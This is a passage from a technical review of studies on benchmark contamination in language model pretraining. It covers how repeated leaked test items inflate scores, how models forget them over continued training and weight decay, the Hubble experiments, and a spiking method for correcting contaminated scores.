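A larger model might complete more passages just because it predicts text better. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not show the same growth. GPT-2 plays roughly the same role as the held-out questions in the contamination experiments. Its low score also means that nearly all the passages were ones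 a model could complete only by having seen them, so the ceiling is much less of a problem.

The findings agree with those of Bordt and colleagues on the direction of both effects but differ on how many copies are needed. Four copies were enough to raise multiple-choice accuracy by 6 to 16 points in compute-optimal models, whereas text with so few duplicates was rarely extractable. This difference is expected because extraction requires 50 correct tokens in a row. A model that cannot recite a benchmark may therefore still have an inflated score.

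Bordt and colleagues also provide stronger evidence that repetition itself is the cause, because they randomly chose which questions to repeat. Carlini and colleagues relied on duplicates already in the Pile, and text that people copy often differs from text that they do not. Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words, and found that sequences with 138 to 158 copies were extractable more often than sequences with 159 to 196. Most of the sequences in the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

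Across model families, larger models did not always memorize more. Meta trained its OPT models, released in 2022, on a deduplicated collection of text that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or to differences between the two collections. The comparison still shows that size can be a misleading guide to memorization when the number of exposures is unknown.

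### Learning faster or forgetting less

A larger model's score could be inflated more because each copy of the test data affects the model more, or because the model retains more of that effect until the end of training. Researchers disagree on the first explanation. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorize faster, even when the training data have no statistical structure to learn. In the same experiments, the total amount of information a model could memorize grew in proportion to its number of parameters.

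However, total capacity is unlikely to explain Bordt and colleagues' results. Their smallest model scored 96% on the questions it had seen 144 times, so it had enough capacity for at least that group. After four copies, it had not memorized each question strongly enough.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models forgot less, but the results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster. The researchers calculated how training on a passage, and on all the other text, would change the model's loss on that passage at different points in training. For memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the data, updates from the other text tended to undo what the model had learned, so the model needed repetition to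 keep them memorized. The other text had little of this effect on memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer.

That analysis covers only 32 passages of each type per model, and it measures verbatim recall. The two studies also used very different training data, which may explain why they disagree about speed. Bordt and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they scattered the copies throughout training and compared model sizes only at the end. By then, accuracy depends both on how much the model learned from each copy and on how much of that it forgot while training on later text.

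## How an early leak is forgotten as training continues

In other experiments, Bordt and colleagues stopped the leak early and then trained only on clean text, to find out how quickly a model forgets what it learned from a leak.

### Clean text after a leak

The model had 124 million parameters and was trained on about 37 billion tokens, or 15x Chinchilla. One Chinchilla is the compute-optimal amount of text for a model's size, here about 2.5 billion tokens. The leaked questions appeared only between 1x and 2x Chinchilla, or from about 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens into training. A question with 144 copies therefore came up about once every 17 million tokens during that period.

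When the leak ended, the model's loss was much lower on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones. After one more Chinchilla of clean text, this gap had shrunk considerably, but the model was still more accurate on every leaked group than on the held-out questions. After five Chinchillas of clean text, about 12.5 billion tokens, Bordt and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between leaked and held-out questions, even for questions with 144 copies.

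They call this complete forgetting, but only in terms of accuracy, so a small effect on the loss or a difference of a point or two may have remained. Other experiments suggest that post-training can bring back a leak's effect on the score after it has disappeared.

The leak also came after the model had learned a good deal about language. Leaks in the first few percent of a run may fade even sooner.

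Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues had already found similar forgetting in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), though they tested for traces of a text rather than higher scores. They trained a 110-million-parameter language model on a single pass through C4, a large collection of web text, and at one point inserted a batch of 4,096 random strings, some of them repeated up to 100 times. At first, the model gave the inserted strings a lower loss than other random strings of the same kind, but after at most 10,000 further steps the inserted strings no longer stood out. Strings repeated more often stood out more at first and took longer to be forgotten. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget benchmark questions at a different speed from random strings.

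### New text and repeated text

In a variation of the first experiment, Bordt and colleagues replaced the fresh text after the leak with 100 million tokens, used repeatedly. Each further Chinchilla of training was now 25 passes over this text. The loss gap between leaked and held-out questions shrank at first, then settled above zero, possibly because a model that has already fitted a small text changes its parameters only slightly when trained on it again, which does little to disturb what it learned from the leak.

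This may explain why an earlier study, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), found that forgetting stops. The researchers trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They interrupted training to show the model a batch of unseen text once, then resumed training for many more passes over WikiText. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely next token, given the text before it. The share of memorized tokens in the batch fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. For the 125-million-parameter model, this baseline was practically the same whether the batch came in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass.

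The baseline rose with model size, and Tirumala and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less. But larger models also correctly predict more tokens in text they have never seen, and the researchers did not subtract the score of a model that had never trained on the batch from the baseline. Some of the rise may therefore reflect better prediction in general. The comparisons of leaked with held-out questions avoid this problem.

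*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), a study of image classifiers, is even less comparable. It reports that networks never forgot 91.7% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, once they had learned them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figure was 31.3%. These networks saw every image again on each pass, whereas a model does not see leaked test data again after an early leak stops.

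However, a model trained repeatedly on the same data can still forget most of a leak. Jagielski and colleagues also trained a speech recognition model for many passes over the same recordings. They inserted random strings 20 times each and removed them after 50,000 steps. Within 10,000 more steps, the strings had become about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than strings the model had never seen, so any lasting memory of them was small.

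Pretraining runs that repeat some of their sources a few times lie between the extremes that Bordt and colleagues tested. The results suggest that models trained this way forget leaked test data more slowly than models trained on entirely new text, but they do not show how much more slowly.

### Early, late and evenly spaced copies

If only forgetting mattered, copies near the end of a run would raise the score most. Bordt and colleagues tested this with their earlier runs, in which they had inserted the copies at random positions. By chance, some questions had most of their copies early in the run and others had most of them late. To have enough data, the researchers pooled the questions regardless of how many times each had been copied, then compared them by the average position of their copies.

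As expected, inflation was smallest for questions seen mostly early in training. But it was largest for questions whose average position was in the middle, not for those seen mostly late. Bordt and colleagues suggest that spreading copies of a question evenly over the run helps the model remember it, much as spaced repetition helps people learn vocabulary.

An average position in the middle is weak evidence of even spacing, though, because four copies spread over the run have the same average position as four copies bunched together halfway through. Combining questions with different numbers of copies may also have distorted the result. With 144 random copies, the average position is within about 5% of the run's length from the midpoint for 95% of the questions. With four copies, the figure is almost 30%. If the researchers sorted all the questions together, the middle group would contain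 a larger share of the heavily repeated ones and would show more inflation for that reason alone. Calculating the effect of position separately for each number of copies and then averaging would avoid this problem, but the paper's description fits either procedure.

Another possible explanation is the falling learning rate, which also complicated Magar and Schwartz's timing experiment on BERT. Copies in the middle of training could have the greatest effect because the model still learns fairly quickly then and has less time left to forget them than it would after an early copy.

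Tirumala and colleagues tested spacing directly by inserting the special batch at regular intervals of different lengths, and found almost no effect. The share of tokens that the model still remembered changed by about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about one point when they varied the number of repetitions. Their model trained repeatedly on the same 103 million tokens, so it may have forgotten too little for spacing to matter. The low inflation from early copies fits the other forgetting experiments, but confirming the benefit of even spacing requires an experiment that fixes the number of copies and varies the intervals between them.

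### Forgetting in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B

To test larger models, Bordt and colleagues turned to OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. They took OLMo-7B after 300,000 training steps and OLMo-1B after 369,000, by which point the two had seen roughly the same amount of text. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Insert every question from HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA four times, each with its correct answer.
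2. Measure the rise in accuracy over the clean model.
3. Continue pretraining on OLMo's normal data and measure how much of the rise remains.

The leak raised OLMo-7B's accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Training then continued for 25,000 steps, 13% of those remaining in the original run, which took six weeks on four H100 processors. This removed 87% of the gain, leaving about 2 points. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, the score no longer differed significantly from the clean model's. On HellaSwag and PIQA, scores were still inflated by about 2 points.

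OLMo-1B gained 15 points from the leak, then lost 96% of that gain in about 3,500 steps, or 1% of its remaining training. The researchers leaked the benchmarks in full, leaving no held-out questions, so the gains may partly come from learning the test format.

The 7B model needed far more text than the 1B model to forget the leak. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters, so Bordt and colleagues stretched the 1B model's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, and it then closely matched the 7B curve. The larger model thus seemed to need 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share of the leak.

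Both models forgot at about the same rate per Chinchilla. If the pattern holds, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same amount of text, has only a tenth as many Chinchillas of training in which to forget a leak. Increasing the text in proportion to the parameters would keep the degree of forgetting the same. This helps reconcile the studies of model size. A larger model can forget more slowly per token, as Tirumala and colleagues and Lesci and colleagues found, and still forget just as much if its training run is long for its size.

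However, the pattern is based on two models, and the averages do not fit it exactly. Multiplying 3,500 steps by 5.9 gives about 20,700, by which point OLMo-7B should have lost 96% of its gain, but it had lost only 87% after 25,000 steps. The difference is less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, so it could be noise, but it could also mean that larger models forget a little more slowly than the pattern predicts. Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect on forgetting in image classifiers, though they thought even their smallest model might have been large enough to memorize a great deal.

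A batch of OLMo-1B's training data contains about 4 million tokens. If OLMo-7B's batches are the same size, its 25,000 steps covered about 100 billion tokens, or roughly three quarters of the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model its size. On that estimate, both OLMo models lost most of the score inflation before reaching their Chinchilla-optimal amounts. The 124-million-parameter model still showed inflation after training on its full Chinchilla-optimal amount, but some of its test questions had up to 144 copies in the training data, compared with four for the OLMo models.

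### How weight decay removes old updates

Bordt and colleagues also looked for a cause of forgetting whose effect they could calculate for models too large to experiment on. They found a possible cause in AdamW, a widely used optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the procedure that changes the parameters after each batch).

AdamW changes the parameters in two ways at every step. It first shrinks all of them slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay, then adds an update calculated from the latest batch. If θ stands for the parameters, γ for the learning rate, λ for the weight decay setting and g for the rescaled gradient (the direction in which the loss on recent batches rises), step t is:

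θₜ = (1 − γₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − γₜgₜ

Applying this rule twice, starting from the initial parameters θ₀, gives:

θ₂ = (1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₁λ) θ₀ − (1 − γ₂λ) γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂

The update from the first batch, γ₁g₁, is still there after the second step, but it has shrunk by the factor (1 − γ₂λ). Every further step shrinks it again. After n steps, the update from step s has the remaining weight:

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − γₙλ)

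This product is the cumulative weight decay. The final parameters are the sum of the initial parameters and all the updates, each multiplied by its remaining weight. An update whose remaining weight is close to zero no longer contributes directly to the model.

The number of steps this takes follows from the logarithm. For any x between 0 and 1, ln(1 − x) is at most −x. The logarithm of w is therefore at most −λ times the sum of the learning rates, and that sum equals the number of steps times the average learning rate. The remaining weight is guaranteed to be no more than ε when:

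number of steps ≥ ln(1/ε) ÷ (λ × average learning rate)

Suppose the weight decay setting is 0.1 and the average learning rate is 0.0003. Each step then shrinks old updates by 0.003%, so their remaining weight halves about every 23,000 steps. With ε = 0.05, the remaining weight falls to 5% after about 100,000 steps (ln(1/0.05) / 0.00003). With batches of 4 million tokens, that is 400 billion tokens.

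The formula is based on steps, not tokens, so doubling the batch size halves the decay over the same text unless the learning rate also changes. The decay slows when the learning rate falls, which helps preserve what the model learned shortly before. Jagielski and colleagues observed something similar in an image classifier. When they cut its learning rate to a tenth partway through training, the classifier forgot images seen just before the cut more slowly than images seen just after it.

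### Forgetting faster than weight decay

To test the role of weight decay, Bordt and colleagues took the contaminated 124-million-parameter model at the end of the leak and continued training it with four different weight decay settings. The model forgot the questions with 144 copies faster at higher settings. The time scales ranged from 120 steps at the highest setting to 62,500 at the default of 0.1. In all four cases, the effect of the leak faded faster than the cumulative weight decay.

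*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the higher the weight decay during pretraining, the smaller the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on unseen text. This result supports a causal role for weight decay, though it covers the training data in general.

But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. When Bordt and colleagues switched it off, old updates kept their full weight, yet the model still forgot much of the leak. It forgot somewhat more slowly, and after five Chinchillas the questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage. Updates from later text must therefore cancel part of what the model learned from the leak. Eichin and colleagues found such cancelling in the Pythia models, where weight decay added to the effect.

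The OLMo results suggest that later text can cause much more forgetting than weight decay does. With the values in the worked example, weight decay leaves 90% of an update after 3,500 steps and 47% after 25,000. OLMo-1B, however, had lost 96% of its inflation after 3,500 steps, and OLMo-7B had lost 87% after 25,000. Weight decay would have to be about 30 times as strong as in the example to remove 96% of an update in 3,500 steps. Inflation need not fall in proportion to the update, because a small drop in the probability of the right answer can be enough to make the model get it wrong again. Even so, cumulative weight decay seems more useful as an upper limit on how long forgetting takes than as a prediction of its speed.

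### Estimates for OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B

Bordt and colleagues assume that forgetting is at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay, which they can calculate for any run from the learning rates and the weight decay setting. For the original run of OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had almost no weight left by the end. For Llama 3 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those parts of training.

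This argument's weak point is that an update can influence the final model even after its own weight has reached zero. An early leak changes the parameters, and every later update depends on those changed parameters. The formula leaves out this effect. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they also tested forgetting by experiment.

Jagielski and colleagues give two examples of such lasting influence. In the first, they constructed data for k-means, a simple method of sorting data points into clusters, so that one early outlier determined which clusters were merged. Adding more data did not reverse this effect. In the second, they trained a small image classifier in a fixed order. Someone who knew the order and all the training data could rerun the training with and without a particular image and compare the results with the actual model. Even after 95 passes, this comparison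 showed with 97% accuracy whether the fifth pass had included the image. Without such knowledge, the image's influence became steadily harder to detect.

The examples show that zero remaining weight does not prove that an early leak has no influence, but neither shows that the leak keeps a benchmark score high. A small, lasting difference in the parameters may be detectable to someone with perfect knowledge of the training without affecting which answer the model chooses. Only experiments can show whether the influence favours the leaked answers, and Bordt and colleagues planted no test items in a model larger than OLMo-7B.

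The estimate for OLMo-7B fits those experiments well. The full run used 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, so more than ten times the optimal amount came after a leak at the 40% mark. That is twice the multiple at which the score inflation from 144 copies disappeared in the small model.

Llama 3 405B is a less clear case. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which is less than 2x Chinchilla for a model of this size. A leak 10% of the way through training would have been followed by about 1.7 Chinchillas of text. If forgetting depends on tokens per parameter, as the OLMo comparison suggests, this is probably enough to remove most of the effect of a few copies. It may be too little for questions with many copies, since the 124-million-parameter model still showed inflation after one Chinchilla. The weight decay formula does not account for the number of copies.

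### Traces of 144 copies in a later run

A later experiment casts some doubt on complete forgetting, even after 5x Chinchilla. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens (7x Chinchilla). To save computation, they ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run, which together changed 1.8% of the data. Short test runs showed no evidence of interactions between the experiments. The modified model scored 55.15% on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, almost the same as its clean counterpart's 55.51%.

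One of the ten experiments repeated the leak between the first and second Chinchilla, using the same pool of benchmark questions as before. The model again forgot most of it, but after five more Chinchillas, the questions with 144 copies still had a statistically significant advantage in accuracy. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that the model may never entirely forget such heavy contamination. They say this agrees with the earlier study, but the text of that study reports a significant remaining advantage only for the run without weight decay.

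Oddly, questions with the fewest copies also kept a significant advantage, whereas those with intermediate numbers of copies did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. That is plausible, but such differences could also explain some or all of the advantage of the questions with 144 copies. One could check this by subtracting the clean twin's accuracy on each group, which would remove the differences in difficulty.

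Bordt and Pawelczyk also scattered other questions throughout the training run. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Bordt and colleagues had earlier trained a compute-optimal model with 1.6 billion parameters, in which the same numbers of copies raised accuracy by 15.6 and 43.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design, training text and question format. Still, the longer run seems to have removed nearly all the inflation from four copies but less than 60% of the inflation from 144.

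The positions of the copies help explain the difference. When 144 copies of each question are scattered at random over seven Chinchillas, about 20 of them fall in the last Chinchilla, where the model has little time left to forget them. With four copies of each, more than half the questions have no copy in that last stretch.

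## Hubble: test items inserted at known counts and times in 1B and 8B models

Bordt and colleagues added test items to OLMo-7B's training data for only a short time, partway through training. Wei and colleagues studied whole training runs at that scale by training Hubble, a family of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, from scratch. They released the models, the training text and a record of every inserted item. Besides test items, they inserted book passages, biographies and chat logs to study copyright and privacy. Some of their findings cover all these kinds of text and others only one.

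### Contaminated models and their clean twins

Hubble has eight core models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and contamination (with or without inserted test items). Each contaminated model has a clean counterpart trained on almost the same web text in almost the same order. The 100-billion-token corpus is the first part of the 500-billion-token corpus, and Wei and colleagues inserted the same items into both.

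They leaked five established benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and PopQA. In WinoGrande, the model decides which of two nouns belongs in the blank in a sentence. PopQA asks short factual questions, and the model has to write the answer itself. The procedure was as follows:

1. Drop every test item that already appears word for word in the web text.
2. Randomly assign each remaining item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some small datasets skip 4 and 64).
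3. Insert each copy, with its correct answer, as a separate document at a random point between two web documents.
4. Train the model, then test it and its twin on all the items, including those with 0 copies.

The design allows comparisons with held-out items as well as with a clean twin. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items each at 0 copies and 1 copy. With 1,000 items and accuracy near 50%, the 90% margin of error is about plus or minus 2.6 points. The groups with more copies are smaller, with about ten times as many items at 1 copy as at 256.

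The insertions, including the books and biographies, total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the shorter corpus and 0.016% of the longer one. The test items alone make up a smaller share. To check that the different kinds of inserted text did not affect one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one kind. The model trained with only the test sets inserted scored about the same on them as the model with all three kinds.

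### Gains at each number of copies

Wei and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of copies. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculated gains from the published accuracies. They mainly study whether a model's "forecasts" of past events draw on training data that contains the outcomes, and they used Hubble to test their methods on a known leak. The results below are average gains in percentage points across MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens.

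| Comparison | 0 copies | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model minus clean twin | −2.2 | −1.0 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| The same, corrected for the difference at 0 copies | 0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| Leaked minus held-out items in the contaminated model | 0 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

The contaminated model scored 2.2 points below its uncontaminated counterpart on items that had never leaked. Zhang and Stadie treat this gap as a baseline difference between two separately trained models and remove it in the second row. If the leak made the model worse at unseen items, as it seems to have done on WinoGrande, the first row may be the better measure. The choice matters little at 16 copies or more, but it affects whether a single copy appears to raise or lower the score.

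Zhang and Stadie also tested whether the gain rises with the number of copies. The five gains are in the same order as the five counts, and their permutation test gives p = 0.0083. Five values can be ordered in 120 ways, so this is the lowest p-value the test could give (1/120). The test supports a rising trend but doesn't measure its steepness or the effect of one copy. The clean twin, which had trained on none of the test items, also varied in accuracy by up to 5.1 points between the groups of items. Differences in difficulty that large cannot explain a gain of 20 points, but they could easily hide or imitate a gain of one point.

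In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found higher accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA when test items were inserted just once. They do not list MMLU or WinoGrande among the benchmarks where a single copy raised accuracy.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These can be estimated from a simulation in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of the Hubble researchers. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of which had leaked, and measured the error as the difference between the contaminated score and the clean twin's score on the same test. They used the twin's answers for the other 70%, so the whole error came from the leaked items, and dividing it by 0.3 gives the approximate gain on those items. On MMLU, an error of 13.1 points implies a gain of about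 44. The next table gives these estimated gains, in percentage points, for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 8 | 39 | 80 |
| MMLU | 6 | 21 | 44 |
| HellaSwag | 3 | 17 | 19 |
| PIQA | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| WinoGrande, blank filled in | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 5 | 6 | 13 |

These are upper limits, because the published errors also include random variation between the simulated tests. This variation could account for most of the value in the first column, at least on the benchmarks with the smallest errors, but it makes little difference in the last column.

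The gains in the last column differ mostly because the clean model has more room to improve on some benchmarks than on others. The clean 8B model already answers 80% of PIQA questions correctly, so a leak can add only about 20 points, and 64 or more copies add 18. It answers fewer than 20% of PopQA questions correctly, which makes a gain of 80 points possible. HellaSwag is close to its maximum gain after 16 copies, while MMLU and PopQA gain about twice as much from 64 or more copies as from 16.

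The two reanalyses give different sizes for the largest gains. The last column averages about 24 points over the four benchmarks that Zhang and Stadie used, but they report 36 to 38 for the same comparison with the twin. The two teams probably scored some benchmarks differently, since Wei and colleagues provide several scoring rules for the same items. Both reanalyses show a steep rise between 1 and 16 copies, but neither average is a definitive measure of the effect.

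### Longer training and larger models

On nearly all the tasks, memorization in the 8B models rose more slowly with the number of copies after 500 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and found it for test sets, books and biographies. This agrees with the results of Bordt and colleagues for much smaller models.

However, MMLU is a poor benchmark for measuring dilution in percentage points. The clean 8B model scores 28%, barely above guessing, after 100 billion tokens and 54% after 500 billion. The most a leak could add therefore falls from 72 points to 46, even if the model memorizes the questions equally well. PIQA is more suitable because the clean score rises only from 79% to 80%.

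Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the corpus. The length of training after the last copy could matter just as much. One could test the first explanation by comparing items with 16 copies in the shorter run to items with 64 copies in the longer run, since both make up almost the same share of the text. If that share decides the outcome, the two groups should show similar memorization.

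A model has, on average, half of the training run to forget a single, randomly placed copy. Wei and colleagues put the 500-billion-token runs at about 22x Chinchilla for the 1B model and 3.7x for the 8B model. After a single copy, the 8B model therefore trains for an average of 0.4x Chinchilla in the shorter run and 1.9x in the longer one. For the 1B model, the averages are 2.2x and 11x. If forgetting depends on the number of tokens per parameter, as the OLMo experiments suggested, a single copy should have the most effect on the 8B model in the shorter run and the least on the 1B model in the longer one.

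When both models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model needed fewer copies than the 1B model to show an effect, again across all kinds of text. For MMLU, Wei and colleagues also measured how well the loss separates leaked from held-out questions, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question has a lower loss than a randomly chosen held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the loss does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

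| Copies of an MMLU question | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values for the clean 8B model, which was not trained on any of these questions, range from 0.46 to 0.51, so small departures from 0.5 are noise, and neither model shows a clear trace of a single copy. At higher counts the two models differ greatly. The 8B model separates questions with 16 copies better than the 1B model separates questions with 64.

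This comparison has the same weakness as the first series of runs by Bordt and colleagues, in which every model trained on the same amount of text. The 1B model had six times as many tokens per parameter as the 8B model, and so more time to forget relative to its size. A fairer comparison would set the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens (4.4x Chinchilla) against the 8B model trained on 500 billion (3.7x). A test item repeated the same number of times makes up a five times smaller share of the larger model's training text, so if its score still rose at lower counts, that would be much stronger evidence that size itself has an effect.

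Wei and colleagues also trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers but about the same number of parameters. The models with more layers memorized slightly more.

### Leaks in one half or one quarter of training

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens each. One model received all the insertions in the first half of training, one in the second half, and each of the other four in a different quarter. The standard contaminated model received the same items, with the same number of copies, throughout training.

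The model given the test items only in the first quarter of training did not retain them at the end. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than the standard contaminated model. So 256 copies of a test question can have a strong effect or no effect that these tests detect, depending on when they appear in training.

Wei and colleagues state these results for the inserted texts in general, and their full evaluations include the test sets, but their curves of forgetting during training cover only Wikipedia passages and sentences from MRPC, a collection of paraphrased news sentences. For MRPC, they checked whether the model preferred the version it had seen to a paraphrase. They tested the models every 2,000 steps on texts with 256 copies. In each of the four quarter runs, memorization rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. The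 curves are good evidence that forgetting begins as soon as the exposure stops, but weaker evidence of how quickly a benchmark score returns to normal, because a score can fall faster or more slowly than the memory of a passage.

The first-quarter result fits the earlier experiments on forgetting. After the leak, the model trained on another 75 billion tokens, about 3.3 times the Chinchilla-optimal number for its size. Bordt and colleagues' small model showed no inflation after five times the optimal number for its size.

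Weight decay alone cannot explain this much forgetting. With the learning rates and weight decay that Wei and colleagues used, a parameter update from the end of the first quarter keeps slightly more than half its original size at the end of training. Updates from later text must have undone much of what remained, as they seem to have done in the OLMo models.

The late leak had the stronger effect even though the average learning rate in the last quarter of training was only about a sixth of that in the first. In Magar and Schwartz's much shorter BERT runs, however, a late leak produced no exploitation.

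Bordt and colleagues placed copies at random throughout training, so only about one question in 256 with four copies would have had all of them in the last quarter, the extreme case tested directly in Hubble. This difference may explain why their result also seems to contradict Hubble's, with the most inflation when the average position of an item's copies was in the middle of training. Putting all the copies in one quarter also placed them four times closer together, so the Hubble timing runs cannot show whether the late leak was stronger only because it was late or also because it was concentrated.

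### Unseen items, altered items and other formats

Hubble found little evidence that training on leaked test items helps a model answer other items from the same test. On items that were never inserted, the contaminated models did no better than their uncontaminated counterparts, apart from small gains on PopQA and under some scoring rules for HellaSwag. They did worse on WinoGrande and under a few other scoring rules for HellaSwag.

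A separate evaluation of the 1B models gave a similar result. Wei and colleagues note that the inserted WinoGrande and PIQA items came from those benchmarks' training sets, so the usual evaluation questions were also new to the models. After 100 billion tokens of training, the clean model scored 74% on PIQA and the contaminated model scored 75%, while both scored 59% on WinoGrande. After 500 billion tokens, their scores were identical to the nearest percentage point on both benchmarks.

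A leak can also lower a score, as it did on WinoGrande. The benchmark's items come in pairs that differ slightly but have opposite answers. One sentence might read "The jug did not fit in the bag because the ___ was too big", and its partner would end in "too small". Wei and colleagues put only one sentence from each pair in the training data, then tested the models on the partners. Accuracy on these partners was lower than on WinoGrande items unrelated to the leak, probably because a model trained on "because the jug was too big" also gives "jug" a high probability in the partner sentence, where the right answer is "bag".

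Changing the format can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues leaked some WinoGrande items as complete sentences with the blank filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions followed by the answer. The model did worse on leaked items tested in the other format than on items that had never leaked. For items leaked as multiple-choice questions and tested as complete sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. They suggest that a handful of leaked items in pretraining is too few to teach the task, so the model memorizes only the text.

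Wei and colleagues measured the gains at high counts using the same wording and format as in the leak, so an evaluator who uses a different prompt may find a smaller gain, or even a loss.

The 1B and 8B models that trained on paraphrased MMLU questions stayed at chance on the originals, even though GPT-4.1 mini had written a separate paraphrase for each time a question was to be inserted. Both models trained on only 100 billion tokens, after which even the clean 8B model can barely do MMLU, so the experiment doesn't show whether the paraphrases would have helped a model that could do the test. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens would have been a better choice for testing this.

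The same two models did learn from paraphrased biographies of fictional people. Given all of a biography except one fact, the 8B model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, it did better than that model. The results may differ from those on MMLU because the biography test requires a fact, which is the same in every paraphrase, whereas the MMLU test requires the letter of an option, which the model has to connect with a new wording of the question.

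### Using known leaks to correct a score

Wei, Li and colleagues used Hubble to test a way of removing inflation from a contaminated score. They propose that developers deliberately leak some test items at known counts, which they call spiking. Because the developer knows which items leaked, they can be used to calibrate two estimates for every other item:

- *m*, the probability that the item leaked, which comes from how likely the model finds its least predictable tokens.
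- *c*, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak, which comes from another model's confidence in the right answer.

If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is:

corrected score = average over all items of [*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*]

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, with *m* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. A simpler method uses only *m* and gives less weight to items that probably leaked.

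Wei, Li and colleagues set aside half the Hubble items for calibration and drew the simulated tests from the rest. The next table shows the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points, for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. In the last two rows, the leaked items are only those that were easiest or hardest for the clean twin. The combined method here uses Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba, to estimate *c*.

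| Leaked items | No correction | Less weight for likely leaks | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, easy items | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard items | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

When leaks are random and each leaked item has 16 or more copies, the combined method removes most of the error. With a single copy, there is little error to correct and the model barely distinguishes leaked from unseen items, so the correction slightly increases the error. On PopQA with 64 or 256 copies, the combined method reduces the error from 24.0 to 9.1 points, but the remaining error is still substantial.

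The last two rows show that inflation depends heavily on which items leak. A leak of easy items hardly changes the score, and the correction then does harm by treating correct answers as inflated. A leak of hard items adds 29 points, and giving those items less weight leaves a test that is too easy. Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on news-style documents about past events, but included the outcomes for only one copy. With 64 documents per event, that copy's forecasts improved about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

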